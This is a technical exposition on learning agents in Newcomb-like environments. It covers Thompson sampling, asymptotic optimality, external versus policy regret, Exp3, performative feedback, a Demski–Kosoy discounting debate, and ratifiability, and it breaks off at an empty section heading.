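Thompson proposed the method now called Thompson sampling in 1933, for choosing among options with unknown payoffs. In the version of Leike and colleagues, the agent repeats three steps:

1. It draws one environment at random, using its current probabilities.
2. It follows the best policy for that environment for one effective horizon.
3. It updates its probabilities on everything it has observed and draws again.

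Suppose the agent gives probability 0.7 to the act-matching predictor and 0.3 to a fair coin that decides in each round whether the box is full, and it actually faces the coin. With probability 0.7 it draws the predictor and one-boxes. The first time it one-boxes and finds the box empty, it rules out the predictor, so it two-boxes from the next draw on, which is best against the coin.

Leike and colleagues prove that Thompson sampling is asymptotically optimal in mean in any countable class of environments, including random ones, provided the prior gives the true environment positive probability. The result holds without any condition on the discount function, but the proof gives no rate of convergence.

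Leike's thesis explains informally why the method works. Some environments have a best policy that also does well in the true environment. The true environment is one of these, so the agent always has a real chance of drawing one. Other environments predict too much reward. If the agent draws one of them, it gets less than expected and learns from that. If an environment predicts too little reward, following its best policy might never reveal the error, but the agent considers it less likely whenever it draws an environment of the first kind and gets more reward than the low prediction.

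Thompson sampling isn't strongly asymptotically optimal, because the agent acts on each sampled environment for a whole horizon. In the counterexample, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step. A detour that gives no reward at first might have become worthwhile since the agent last tried it, so the agent has to keep testing it. After the first step of the detour, the agent would do better to turn back, but it continues because the detour is worthwhile in the environment it sampled. With a discount factor of 0.9, this puts the agent's value at least 0.045 below the optimum infinitely often.

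In 2016, it was still unknown whether any randomised policy could be strongly optimal. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) presents an agent that is strongly optimal in all computable environments, including random ones, as long as its horizon stays bounded. The agent considers "expeditions" of every length, each chosen to teach it as much as possible about which environment it is in. The more it expects to learn from an expedition, the more likely it is to take that expedition's next step. It decides afresh at every step, so it completes a ten-step expedition only if it chooses that expedition ten times. The prior leaves only a finite amount to learn, so the probability of exploring falls to zero.

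The optimistic agent in *Optimistic Agents are Asymptotically Optimal* (2012) acts on the most favourable hypothesis that it hasn't excluded. For a finite class of stochastic environments, it is asymptotically optimal with high probability.

### Why Bayes-optimal agents stop exploring

A Bayes-optimal agent explores only if it expects the information to gain it more discounted reward than it gives up by exploring. Suppose there are 101 options. The first gives a reward of 0.99 per step, one of the others gives 1, and the remaining 99 give nothing. An agent with a discount factor of 0.9 that considers each of the 100 others equally likely to be the best should always choose the first, so it forever gets 0.01 less per step than it could. Thompson sampling eventually finds the best option, but it has to try about 50 options on average and loses a total reward of about 50 in doing so. It needs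 roughly 5,000 steps to catch up with the Bayes-optimal agent in total undiscounted reward, and by then discounting has made further rewards almost worthless.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI was weakly optimal in the class of all computable environments. Laurent Orseau refuted this in 2010, and his argument applies to every Bayes-optimal policy whose prior gives each of these environments positive probability. Such a prior need not be designed to mislead the agent, unlike the dogmatic priors in the previous section.

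In one environment, staying put gives a reward of 1/2 per step and exploring gives nothing for almost a whole effective horizon. If the agent kept exploring there, it would come to predict these losses accurately while still giving real weight to the environment it is in, where staying put is better, so it eventually stops exploring. Another environment in the class is the same up to that point but gives a reward of 1 for exploring afterwards. In that environment, the agent never discovers the higher reward and has a gap of 1/2 from then on. Orseau calls this the "good enough effect". Adding phases of exploration to a Bayes-optimal policy restores weak optimality if the horizon grows more slowly than the agent's age.

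### Learning when the predictor reads probabilities

The definition applies to Newcomb-like environments if V*_μ(h_t) is the value of the best continuation when the predictor responds to that continuation. This works well in the running example, where the predictor reads the agent's probabilities. Always one-boxing earns 10 per round after any history, so it has no gap, while always two-boxing has a gap of 5.

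Asymptotic optimality guarantees don't easily carry over to Newcomb-like environments, because their proofs assume that the environment responds only to the agent's acts. Bell and colleagues prove that learners which evaluate single acts can miss the best policy in Newcomb-like environments, so Aryal and colleagues favour evaluating policies directly.

Thompson sampling evaluates whole policies, but it can get stuck if it draws a new environment every round. Suppose the agent faces the probability-reading predictor and assigns it probability 0.7. It assigns the remaining 0.3 to a reversed version that fills the box with probability 1 − p, where p is the agent's probability of one-boxing. The agent one-boxes when it draws the predictor and two-boxes when it draws the reversed version, so p is 0.7. The box is then empty with probability 0.3 under the predictor and 0.7 under the reversed version.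 If the agent sees an empty box, it considers the two equally likely, because 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.3 × 0.7. From then on p is 1/2 and both versions fill the box half the time, so the agent cannot learn which one it faces. It earns 7.5 per round instead of 10.

The first empty box has this effect no matter when it appears, and the probability that one ever appears is 3/7. An agent that keeps each draw for several rounds avoids the problem. Its action in the first round determines its action in the second, so p is then 0 or 1 and the agent can tell from the box which version is real. Thompson sampling can learn here because it commits to each draw, although the same commitment prevents it from being strongly optimal in ordinary environments.

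### Predictions made before the current history

Asymptotic optimality gives the wrong ranking when a prediction is made before the history from which the criterion measures value. Suppose a predictor with 99% accuracy examines the agent only once, before the first observation. If it predicts that the agent will one-box in every round whatever happens, it fills the opaque box in every round; otherwise it always leaves the box empty. Measured from the start, always one-boxing has value 0.99 × 10 = 9.9, and always two-boxing has value 0.01 × 15 + 0.99 × 5 = 5.1.

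By round 1,000, the contents of all the boxes have long been fixed. From then on, two-boxing earns 5 more per round than one-boxing, whether the boxes are full (15 against 10) or empty (5 against 0). The agent that always one-boxes has had a gap of 5 since the second round, so it fails all three forms. The agent that always two-boxes has no gap and meets even the strong form, although it most likely earns half as much as the one-boxing agent.

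Asymptotic optimality is an updating standard. Like an updating agent, it looks for the best continuation of a given history, and that history includes the effects of earlier predictions. It excludes rewards that a different policy would have earned through those predictions, which makes no difference in an ordinary environment.

The problem also arises, on a smaller scale, when the predictor acts in every round. In the transparent version, an agent that sees a full box could take both boxes once and go back to one-boxing in the next round, when the predictor reads its policy again. One-boxing on a full box therefore has a gap of 5(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, which is 0.5 at γ = 0.9 and 0.05 at γ = 0.99. At any fixed γ the gap recurs in every round, so the policy with the highest value from the start is not asymptotically optimal in any of the three senses.

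The standard is defensible when the predictor acts only once, because no experience could reveal what that predictor does. If a coin toss before the first round had settled all the boxes, the agent would see the same things, and two-boxing would be the best policy. Only a prior could favour the predictor over the coin toss as the explanation, or the reverse.

### Two limits

So far, time has gone to infinity at a fixed discount factor. The alternative is to measure value from the start and let the discount factor approach 1. This requires a family of policies π_γ, one for each discount factor, such that for every environment μ in the class

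$$V^*_{\mu,\gamma} - V_{\mu,\gamma}(\pi_\gamma) \to 0 \quad \text{as } \gamma \to 1.$$

Early losses now count. If an agent loses 5 in each of the 1,000 rounds it needs to find the best policy, it falls short by 5(1 − γ¹⁰⁰⁰). This is almost 5 at γ = 0.99, about 0.48 at γ = 0.9999 and about 0.05 at γ = 0.99999.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the theory of learning agents, argues for this second limit because it tracks the agent's actual expected utility. The first limit depends only on how the agent does in the distant future, but if an agent mostly cares about the next thousand years, its success a million years from now matters little. Leike and colleagues see the same tension between an asymptotic standard and discounting that favours the present. They would prefer guarantees for finite times, but think these are likely impossible in such general classes without further assumptions.

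The two limits can also make different acts optimal. Against the record-based predictor, one-boxing is better than two-boxing only if the discount factor is above 1/2. At a fixed factor of 0.4, two-boxing therefore remains optimal however long the agent lives, whereas one-boxing becomes optimal as the factor approaches 1. One might object that the discount factor describes what the agent cares about, so an optimality criterion shouldn't change it. Kosoy concentrates on patient agents because an agent that starts in ignorance needs time to learn, and steep discounting leaves it no time to do so.

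The second limit measures from the start, so it ranks always one-boxing above always two-boxing against the predictor that acts once. But no family of policies can satisfy it in a class that also contains the environment where a coin toss settles the boxes before the first round. Always one-boxing falls 5 short of the best policy if the coin settled the boxes, and every other policy falls at least 4.8 short if the predictor settled them, however patient the agent is.

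## Sublinear regret against a class of policies

A learner's regret is the reward it misses compared with the best policy on some list. If Π is the list and the learner plays T rounds in environment μ, its regret is

$$\mathrm{Reg}_T = \max_{\pi' \in \Pi} \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi'}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\mu,\text{learner}}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big].$$

Regret is sublinear if the average Reg_T/T shrinks to zero as T grows. A learner with regret 10√T has lost 1,000 after 10,000 rounds (0.1 per round) and 10,000 after a million (0.01 per round). Unlike asymptotic optimality, regret counts what the agent loses while learning.

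### Learnable classes

A class of environments is learnable if a single family of policies, one for each horizon T, has vanishing average regret in every environment in the class. *An Introduction to Reinforcement Learning for Understanding Infra-Bayesianism* gives the version in which the discount factor approaches 1 and calls it "non-anytime" learnability because the policy may depend on the discount factor.

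The probability-reading predictor and its reversed version together form a learnable class. As before, the agent can two-box in the first round to find out which one it faces. It loses 5 in that round against the ordinary predictor and nothing against the reversed one, so its average regret is at most 5/T.

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes two much larger learnable classes. One consists of bandits, which are environments where each observation depends only on the current act. The other consists of environments with finitely many hidden states in which the agent can get from any state to any other. In both classes, a short run of mistakes does no lasting damage. Some classes that contain traps are not learnable.

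If a countable class of environments is learnable, Bayes-optimal policies learn it under any prior that gives each environment positive probability. Because the class is learnable, some policies have a prior-weighted average regret that goes to zero. Bayes-optimal policies minimize this average, so theirs goes to zero too. Regret is never negative, so it must then go to zero in each environment. For example, if the average is 0.001, an environment with prior probability 0.01 can have a regret of at most 0.1.

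The argument uses only the values of whole policies, so it also works for Newcomb-like environments, provided the agent uses the prior to choose its whole policy. An agent that updates has no such guarantee in these environments. The dogmatic priors of Leike and Hutter also give every environment positive probability. They can do lasting harm to patient agents only because the class of all computable environments is not learnable.

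A policy that learns a class can still fail badly outside it. Suppose act A gives a loss of 0, act B gives a loss of 1, and observations are 0 or 1. Consider a learner that plays B as long as its observations alternate (0, 1, 0, 1, …) and plays A forever after the first deviation. In a bandit environment that tosses a fair coin for each observation, it plays B 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 2 times on average, and this average does not exceed 2.2 in any bandit environment. It therefore learns the class of all such bandits, but it loses 1 per round forever if the observations always alternate. *Performance guarantees* uses a learner of this kind to show that low regret within a broad class does not ensure sensible behaviour elsewhere. The regret bound does not exclude such a learner, though one may doubt that any reasonable training method would produce it.

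### External regret and policy regret

The definition at the start lets the environment respond to the policy on the list. This is policy regret. Most work on online learning uses external regret instead, which keeps the opponent's responses as they were and changes only the learner's acts. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, introduced the term "policy regret" and made the difference explicit. Let r_t(x₁, …, x_t) be the reward in round t after the acts x₁ to x_t. If the learner actually plays X₁, X₂, … and the comparison is with always playing y, the two are

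$$\text{external:}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(X_1,\dots,X_{t-1},y) - r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\big],$$

$$\text{policy:}\quad \mathbb{E}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[r_t(y,\dots,y) - r_t(X_1,\dots,X_t)\big],$$

each maximised over y. In the first formula, the opponent reacts to the learner's real past while the learner somehow plays y in secret. Arora and colleagues point out that this could never happen, and that it is unclear why anyone should want to do well by comparison with it.

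In the running example, the predictor responds to the probability p of one-boxing rather than to past acts, so we hold the boxes fixed for external regret and let them change for policy regret. Per round, this gives:

| Policy | Reward | Best fixed act, same boxes | Best policy, new boxes | External regret | Policy regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always one-box | 10 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
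| One-box with p = 1/2 | 7.5 | 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Always two-box | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |

The two standards recommend opposite behaviour, and a compromise doesn't help. If the agent one-boxes with probability p_t in round t, its external regret in that round is 5p_t and its policy regret is 5(1 − p_t). The two always add up to 5, so over T rounds they add up to 5T however the agent learns. No learner can make both sublinear. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) takes up the question of whether a learner without policy regret must also be free of external regret. Against this predictor, it can't be. (A policy with no external regret here takes only acts that are best given that very policy, which makes it ratifiable.)

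Whether the two formulas conflict depends on the predictor. With the act-matching predictor, the reward depends only on the current act, so the formulas agree and both favour one-boxing. Kosoy makes the same observation about ordinary reinforcement learning in the comments on *Formalising decision theory is hard* (Finnveden, 2019). In a repeated Newcomb's problem, a learner comes to one-box because one-boxing earns more money, even though its model treats its acts as causes, as causal decision theory does.

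The formulas again give different results with the record-based predictor, which fills the box if the agent one-boxed last time. Always one-boxing has an external regret of 5 per round, because two-boxing while the box was full would have earned 15 instead of 10. Always two-boxing has no external regret, because it keeps the box empty, so one-boxing would have earned nothing.

A learner can lower its external regret by earning more or by making its competitors earn less. Arora and colleagues describe the second as a way to cheat, because the learner has learned only how to make its competitors look bad. For example, if some act always provokes the opponent into giving the worst possible reward in the next round, whatever the learner then does, a learner that repeats this act has almost no external regret.

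### Opponents with long and short memories

Policy regret is the more sensible measure against an opponent that reacts, but it is harder to keep low. Arora and colleagues prove that, for every learner, some opponent makes the learner's policy regret grow in proportion to T, even if the list contains only policies that repeat one act forever.

The proof uses only the learner's first act. Let y be an act that the learner chooses with positive probability p in the first round. The opponent gives reward 0 in every later round if the first act was y and reward 1 otherwise. The learner loses about pT on average, while a policy that always repeats some other act loses nothing. With two acts, we can pick y so that p is at least 1/2. External regret is zero throughout, because the learner's current act never affects its current reward.

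This opponent's response depends on the first round, however many rounds have passed. Arora and colleagues obtain a positive result for opponents with memory m, whose response depends only on the current act and the m acts before it. The record-based predictor and a penalty for switching acts both have memory 1.

Their construction takes any learning algorithm with a bound on its external regret and slows it down. It divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds. At the start of a block, the algorithm picks an act, and the agent repeats this act for the whole block. The algorithm then receives a single number, the average reward of the block, and updates once. If the algorithm's external regret over J rounds is at most R(J), with rewards between 0 and 1, the policy regret of the slowed-down version is at most

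$$\tau R(T/\tau) + \frac{Tm}{\tau} + \tau.$$

The first term is the algorithm's own regret over T/τ decisions, each of which counts τ times. The second allows for the first m rounds of each block, when the opponent may still be reacting to the previous block. After those rounds, the opponent responds as if the agent had always played the current act. The last term covers an incomplete block at the end.

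The record-based predictor illustrates this effect. In the first round of a block, one-boxing earns 5 less than two-boxing, because the box's contents depend on the previous block. In each later round, it earns 5 more. Within a block, the algorithm therefore observes a higher total payoff from two-boxing if the block has one round, equal totals if it has two, and a higher total from one-boxing if it has three or more.

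Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave fewer decisions to learn from. For algorithms with R(J) proportional to √J, the best compromise is a block length proportional to T^(1/3), and policy regret then grows as T^(2/3). For the algorithm Exp3 with k acts, the bound is

$$(m+1)\,(7k\log k)^{1/3}\,T^{2/3}$$

plus terms that grow more slowly. With two acts, memory 1 and a million rounds, the blocks are about 47 rounds long and the bound is about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. The payoffs of the running example span 15 rather than 1, so this becomes about 0.64 per round, compared with the 5 that a committed two-boxer loses.

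The agent doesn't need to know m, though the bound grows with m. If it does know m, it can leave the first m rounds of each block out of the average, and the underlying algorithm then only has to handle opponents that don't react. The construction also works when the list includes sequences with a limited number s of switches between acts, though this adds about sτ to the regret. Arora and colleagues give no lower bounds, so their results leave open whether T^(2/3) is the best possible rate and whether an unmodified Exp3 would suffice.

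### Treating each policy as an arm

Repeating one act is often a poor policy, for example when the right act depends on an observation. The direct remedy is to put whole policies on the list and treat each as an arm of a bandit, so that the learner picks a policy, follows it for a round, and records the reward. Exp3, which Auer, Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and Schapire published in its full form in 2002, then works as follows for K policies, with rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1:

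1. Give every policy the weight 1, and choose a small exploration rate η.
2. In each round, draw a policy. With probability η, draw all policies with equal chances; otherwise draw them in proportion to their weights.
3. Follow the policy, and divide the reward by the probability with which step 2 picks it.
4. Multiply the policy's weight by e raised to the power η/K times this number, and return to step 2.

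The division in step 3 corrects for uneven sampling. A policy that the learner tries a tenth of the time gets ten times the credit for each reward, so on average every policy gets credit for what it would earn. With a suitable η, the external regret is at most √(7TK log K), even against opponents that adapt to the learner.

The method handles some problems that learners of single acts fail on. In the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, Exp3 compares only what whole policies earn, so it learns to one-box when the box is full without having to reason about a full box it has never seen. In a repeated counterfactual mugging, it compares the policy of paying, which earns 4,950 per round, with the policy of refusing, which earns 0.

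The bound weakens as K, the number of policies, grows. With two acts and ten possible observations, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 deterministic policies, and with twenty observations there are 2²⁰, more than a million. The bound guarantees an average regret of at most 1% of the reward range only after about 97,000 rounds with 2 policies, 500 million with 1,024, and a trillion with 2²⁰. Exp3 treats two policies that differ after only one rare observation as unrelated, so it learns nothing about one from trying the other.

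The method also implicitly requires the predictor to respond to the policy the learner has just picked and not to the procedure that picked it. This is because the bound limits external regret, which equals policy regret only if each policy's reward depends on the policy just picked.

Suppose the two arms are "one-box" and "two-box", and Exp3 currently picks the first with probability p_t. If the predictor waits for the draw, the arms earn 10 and 5, and Exp3 soon settles on one-boxing. If the predictor reads p_t before the draw, they earn 10p_t and 5 + 10p_t, so two-boxing earns 5 more whatever p_t is. The external-regret bound still holds, but it now guarantees a low payoff. Over a million rounds, it limits external regret to about 46,700. Each round of one-boxing adds 5 to that regret, so the agent one-boxes in fewer than 1% of rounds on average and earns about 5.05 per round, instead of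 the 10 it would earn by always one-boxing.

Arora and colleagues give a more pointed example, in which an opponent copies Exp3's calculations and sets each act's loss equal to the probability they currently assign it. With two acts, Exp3 drifts towards choosing them equally often and loses about 1/2 per round. An agent that stuck to one act would lose less and less, because the copied calculations would assign that act a steadily smaller probability.

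Blocks solve the problem if the predictor reads the agent's probabilities again in each round, just as keeping each draw for several rounds did for Thompson sampling. From the second round of a block, p is 0 or 1, so the calculation for memory 1 applies. Blocks don't help if the predictor reads the sampling probabilities before the draw and fills the boxes for the whole block in advance.

Kosoy notes that a perfect predictor needs either a deterministic agent or access to the agent's random bits. If a predictor responds to probabilities instead, she thinks the agent can hardly learn this from experience. For counterfactual mugging, she suggests letting the agent commit beforehand, so that it can test its assumption about Omega. Abram Demski, another agent foundations researcher, worried that an agent would make foolish commitments before it knew enough and suffer from them forever. Kosoy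 answered that the commitments have to expire after a finite time. A policy that the agent draws for one block is a commitment of this kind.

### Randomised policies and performative feedback

A class of deterministic policies can exclude the best policy, which may be randomized. Suppose the agent one-boxes with probability p, and the predictor never fills the box if p is below 0.4, always fills it if p is above 0.6, and fills it with a probability that rises steadily from 0 to 1 in between. An agent with p = 0.6 finds every box full and earns an average of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 15 = 12 per round, while always one-boxing earns 10. A learner that chooses between the two deterministic policies can bring its regret against them to zero and still earn 2 less per round than the randomized policy.

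There are infinitely many values of p, but if the reward changes continuously and at a limited rate, the learner can try only the values on a grid. In this example the value rises by at most 0.45 when p rises by 0.01, so some policy on a grid with steps of 0.01 comes within 0.45 of the best. A finer grid comes closer but adds arms. With one free probability, the best balance is about T^(1/3) arms, which gives a regret of roughly T^(2/3). With d probabilities to choose, the regret grows to roughly T^((d+1)/(d+2)). To halve the average regret, a learner needs 2^(d+2) times as many rounds, which is 8 times for one probability and 4,096 times for ten.

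Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, show how a learner can do better when it sees more than its reward. They study predictive models that change what they predict. A traffic app, for instance, influences which roads its users take and hence the travel times. If θ stands for the settings of the model and D(θ) for the distribution of data after its release, the expected loss of the model is

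$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta).$$

θ appears twice, because it determines both the data and how well the model does on given data. Jagadeesan and colleagues separate the two by writing DPR(θ, θ′) for the loss of model θ′ on the data that θ brings about. External regret compares PR(θ) with the lowest value of DPR(θ, θ′), and policy regret, which they call performative regret, compares it with the lowest value of PR(θ′). Many earlier procedures converge to a stable point, a model that is best for the data it brings about itself. Always two-boxing is the stable point of the running example. In general, stable points don't minimise PR, so such procedures don't achieve sublinear performative regret.

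After releasing a model, the learner sees samples from D(θ) and can calculate how any other model would have done on them, so it is uncertain only about how much the data would change if it released a different model. For example, suppose the predictor has an accuracy of 0.6, so it fills the box with probability 0.4 + 0.2p, where p is the probability that the learner one-boxes. The learner knows the payoffs and that the probability of a full box changes by at most 0.2 as p goes from 0 to 1. It one-boxes with probability 1/2 for a long time, earns 7.5 per round and finds the box full half the time.

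For any other p, the share of full boxes must then lie between 0.4 and 0.6. Always one-boxing can earn at most 0.6 × 10 = 6, and always two-boxing must earn at least 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 9. The learner can therefore discard always one-boxing without trying it, along with every other policy that one-boxes more than about 29% of the time. If the learner saw only its average reward, and knew only that this changes by at most 7 as p goes from 0 to 1, it could conclude only that always one-boxing and always two-boxing each earn between 4 and 11.

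The algorithm of Jagadeesan and colleagues does this in phases. In each phase it spreads trial models over the settings that remain, discards those that cannot be optimal, and then halves its tolerance for error. Up to logarithmic factors, the regret after T releases is at most

$$\sqrt{T} + T^{\frac{d+1}{d+2}}\,(L_z\epsilon)^{\frac{d}{d+2}},$$

where ε measures how strongly the data react to the model, L_z how strongly the loss reacts to the data, and d is at most the number of settings (and smaller if few models are nearly optimal). If the data barely react, the second term disappears and the regret grows only as √T, even with many settings. For models that merely shift the data by a linear amount, they obtain √T however strong the reaction is.

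The learner must know L_z and ε in advance, and the data must depend only on the current model, not on earlier ones. As with Exp3, the environment must also respond to the model the learner has released, not to how the learner chooses models. A traffic app fits this last condition well because its users react to the estimates they see.

### A dispute over steep discounting

Blocks and trials help an agent only if it is patient enough to wait for the results. In the comments under Finnveden's post, Demski and Kosoy disagree about impatient agents. Demski imagines a fast agent that repeatedly faces a much slower predictor, which learns from the agent's past choices. The encounters are so far apart, and the agent discounts the future so steeply, that the immediate gain from two-boxing outweighs the later gain from one-boxing.

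Against the record-based predictor with a discount factor of 0.4, always two-boxing has value 5 and always one-boxing has value 0.4 × 10 = 4 if the first box is empty. If it is full, the values are 11 and 10. Kosoy concludes that the agent should two-box. The agent prefers to sacrifice the future for short-term gain, so it would get less of what it wants if it one-boxed in any round.

Demski replies that the agent's preferences look inconsistent over time, like those of people who plan to save next year but spend the money when next year comes. At each encounter the agent wants both boxes, yet it wishes it had been an agent that predictably one-boxes, and it would gladly commit to one-boxing next time. He thinks a properly defined notion of regret would penalize the two-boxer for this inconsistency and would let a learner arrive at one-boxing.

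An agent facing the record-based predictor is consistent over time. When it plans its tenth round from the first, it compares the same 5 with the same 4, both discounted by the same factor, and again decides to two-box. A commitment would help only if the predictor could see it before filling the box, and such a predictor would respond to more than past acts. Kosoy agrees that the agent would commit itself in that case, since it could take both boxes now and still find a full box next time.

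Demski then changes the example in this way. The agent and the predictor both have time to think before the first round, and the predictor has the agent's source code, so it is likely to be right from the start. A one-boxer now gets 10 in the first round and a two-boxer gets 5, so even steep discounting can't justify two-boxing. Policy regret supports Demski here, as it supports Kosoy in the original example. Demski accepts two-boxing if the predictor's first guess is fixed or random and only later guesses depend on the agent.

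Kosoy and Demski still disagree about whether the changed example makes sense. Kosoy objects that an agent with far more computing power than the predictor could work out the prediction and do the opposite, so we can't assume that the predictor gets the first round right. Kosoy adds that the agent would have to learn that the predictor is reliable, perhaps by meeting many predictors in turn, and would then learn that boxes tend to be full when it one-boxes. Demski answers that the agent could make itself unpredictable but has no reason to.

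He adds that the promise of future rewards is a weak basis for one-boxing, even in a patient agent. In the last encounter no future rewards remain, so the agent two-boxes, and a predictor that foresees this leaves the box empty whatever happened before. The next-to-last choice therefore can't affect the last box, so the agent two-boxes there too, and the same reasoning extends back through many earlier rounds. The record-based predictor avoids this problem because it looks only at the previous act, so the agent loses nothing by two-boxing in the last round.

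The two come closest to agreeing when Demski suggests that an agent might decide early in its deliberation, while the slow predictor can still predict its choice. Kosoy finds this fairly reasonable and sketches a version that an agent could learn. The predictor simulates the agent in each round and succeeds as long as the agent runs no program too computationally demanding for the predictor to simulate. The agent can then learn that the box will be full if it avoids such programs and one-boxes. If it has no way to exploit the predictor, this is the best it can do, so it should learn to one-box. Her sketch treats the agent's computations as acts with consequences, which gives the agent a reason to think less.

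## Ratifiability, or acts that are best given one's own policy

A policy is ratifiable if every act it prescribes is best given that the agent follows that policy. In the running example, always two-boxing is ratifiable. The predictor leaves the opaque box empty, so taking both boxes yields 5, while taking only the opaque box yields nothing. Always one-boxing isn't ratifiable, because the opaque box is then full and taking both boxes would yield 15 instead of 10.

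The philosopher Richard Jeffrey introduced the idea for single decisions in the second edition of *The Logic of Decision* (1983). Newcomb's problem had convinced him that his evidential theory sometimes recommends the wrong act, and he wanted to rule out such acts without leaving his framework. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains, Jeffrey counted a decision as ratifiable if the chosen act looks best by the probabilities the agent would have once it had finally decided. Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, turns this into a formula. Act A is ratifiable if

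$$U(A \mid A) \ge U(B \mid A) \quad \text{for every alternative } B,$$

where U(B | A) is the expected utility of doing B, calculated with the probabilities the agent would have on learning that it will do A. With Nozick's payoffs and a perfect predictor, one-boxing fails, since U(one-box | one-box) is $1,000,000 and U(two-box | one-box) is $1,001,000. The formula does not avoid causal judgement altogether, because someone must first decide which features of the world the act cannot influence.

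Bell and colleagues extend the idea to learning agents. The policy replaces the decision, and the act is whatever the agent draws from the policy. Comparing acts given a policy needs no further theory of causation, because a Newcomb-like decision process already specifies rewards for acts the policy never takes.

### Strong and weak ratifiability

Let q_π(a | s) be the expected discounted reward of taking act a in state s and following policy π afterwards, while the environment responds to π throughout. A policy is strongly ratifiable if, in each state, every act it takes with positive probability has the highest q_π of all available acts. It is weakly ratifiable if, in each state, the acts it takes with positive probability all have the same q_π, even if some other act would be better. Every deterministic policy is weakly ratifiable, because it takes only one act in each state. Always one-boxing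 in Newcomb's problem is thus weakly ratifiable, but it is not strongly ratifiable, because two-boxing has a higher q_π when the environment responds to a one-boxing policy.

In an ordinary Markov decision process, a policy that is strongly ratifiable in every state satisfies the Bellman optimality equation, so it is optimal. When the environment depends on the policy itself, a strongly ratifiable policy may not be optimal. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing is worth more than one-boxing under every policy, so the only strongly ratifiable policy is to always two-box, which earns half as much as the best policy.

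In Death in Damascus, a problem from Allan Gibbard and William Harper, a man will die tomorrow if he is in the same city as Death. He can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo, and Death has already predicted his choice and picked a city. Bell and colleagues give him a reward of 10 for surviving and have Death pick each city with the same probability as the man does. If he is certain to go to one city, he always dies. If he tosses a fair coin, he survives half the time and earns 5 on average, which is the best he can do. Tossing the coin is also the only strongly ratifiable policy.

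Their asymmetric version pays 5 for meeting Death in Aleppo. If the man goes to Aleppo with probability x, the two acts are worth

$$q(\text{Aleppo}) = 5x + 10(1-x) = 10 - 5x, \qquad q(\text{Damascus}) = 10x.$$

These are equal at x = 2/3, where both are 20/3. The value of the policy is x(10 − 5x) + (1 − x)10x = 20x − 15x², which is also highest at x = 2/3. The ratifiable policy is therefore optimal here.

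The coordination game has several ratifiable policies. Two players each choose a or b, and each gets 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. The opponent draws its act from the agent's own policy. If the agent chooses a with probability p, act a is worth 2p and act b is worth 1 − p. Always a, always b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all strongly ratifiable. A policy's value is 2p² + (1 − p)², so their values are 2, 1 and 2/3. The mixed policy has the lowest value of any policy in the game, but it is ratifiable because neither act does better than the other while the opponent keeps mixing in the same way.

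| Problem | Strongly ratifiable policies | Their values | Best value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Newcomb's problem | always two-box | 5 | 10 |
| Asymmetric Death in Damascus | Aleppo with probability 2/3 | 20/3 | 20/3 |
| Coordination game | always a; always b; a with probability 1/3 | 2; 1; 2/3 | 2 |

An optimal policy can even fail to be weakly ratifiable. In another example from Bell and colleagues, the first of two acts always yields 1 more than the second, but both payoffs fall by 100(p − 1/2)², where p is the probability of the first act. The optimal policy has p = 0.505 and an expected payoff of about 0.5. The only strongly ratifiable policy always takes the first act and has a payoff of −24.

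### Why a learner that settles must settle on a ratifiable policy

Many reinforcement learners estimate the worth of each act in each state and mostly take the act with the highest estimate. Q-learning, for example, moves its estimate for an act part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next state. Bell and colleagues prove that if the policy of such a learner converges, its limit π is strongly ratifiable in every state the learner visits infinitely often. They assume two things:

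1. The learner becomes greedy. The probability that it takes an act whose estimate is clearly below the highest one goes to zero.
2. Its estimates become accurate. If the policy converges to π, the estimates converge to q_π.

Suppose some act is worth 1 less than the best act under π. Once the learner's estimates for the two acts are accurate enough, they differ by at least 1/2. The probability that the learner takes the worse act then goes to zero, so π never takes it. The same argument works for a gap of any size.

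For a learner with a separate estimate for each act in each state, the second assumption holds in every continuous process if the learner tries all acts infinitely often and adjusts its learning rate suitably. If it stops exploring, its estimates may be accurate only for the acts it keeps taking, and the limit need only be weakly ratifiable. A learner that starts by one-boxing and underrates two-boxing can then keep one-boxing and earning 10 per round. If it explored forever, it could not settle on this policy, because it would learn that two-boxing yields 15.

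Bell and colleagues show that every continuous process has a ratifiable policy, so the theorem is not vacuous. With one state and two acts, a policy is the probability p of taking the first act, and comparing the two acts at each p shows why a ratifiable policy exists. If the first act is no better than the second at p = 0, always taking the second is ratifiable. If the first act is no worse at p = 1, always taking it is ratifiable. Otherwise the first act is better at p = 0 and worse at p = 1, so by continuity the two are equally good at some p in between, and that policy is ratifiable.

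In the general case, freezing the environment's response to any policy π leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. This process has at least one optimal policy, and any mixture of optimal acts is also optimal. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem then implies that some policy is optimal in the process frozen at that policy, which makes it strongly ratifiable.

A ratifiable policy may not exist if the environment depends discontinuously on the agent's policy. Suppose Death goes to Damascus exactly when the man's probability of staying there is at least 1/2, and to Aleppo otherwise. If Death goes to Damascus, only fleeing is best, and if Death goes to Aleppo, only staying is best, so no policy is ratifiable.

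### Learners that never settle

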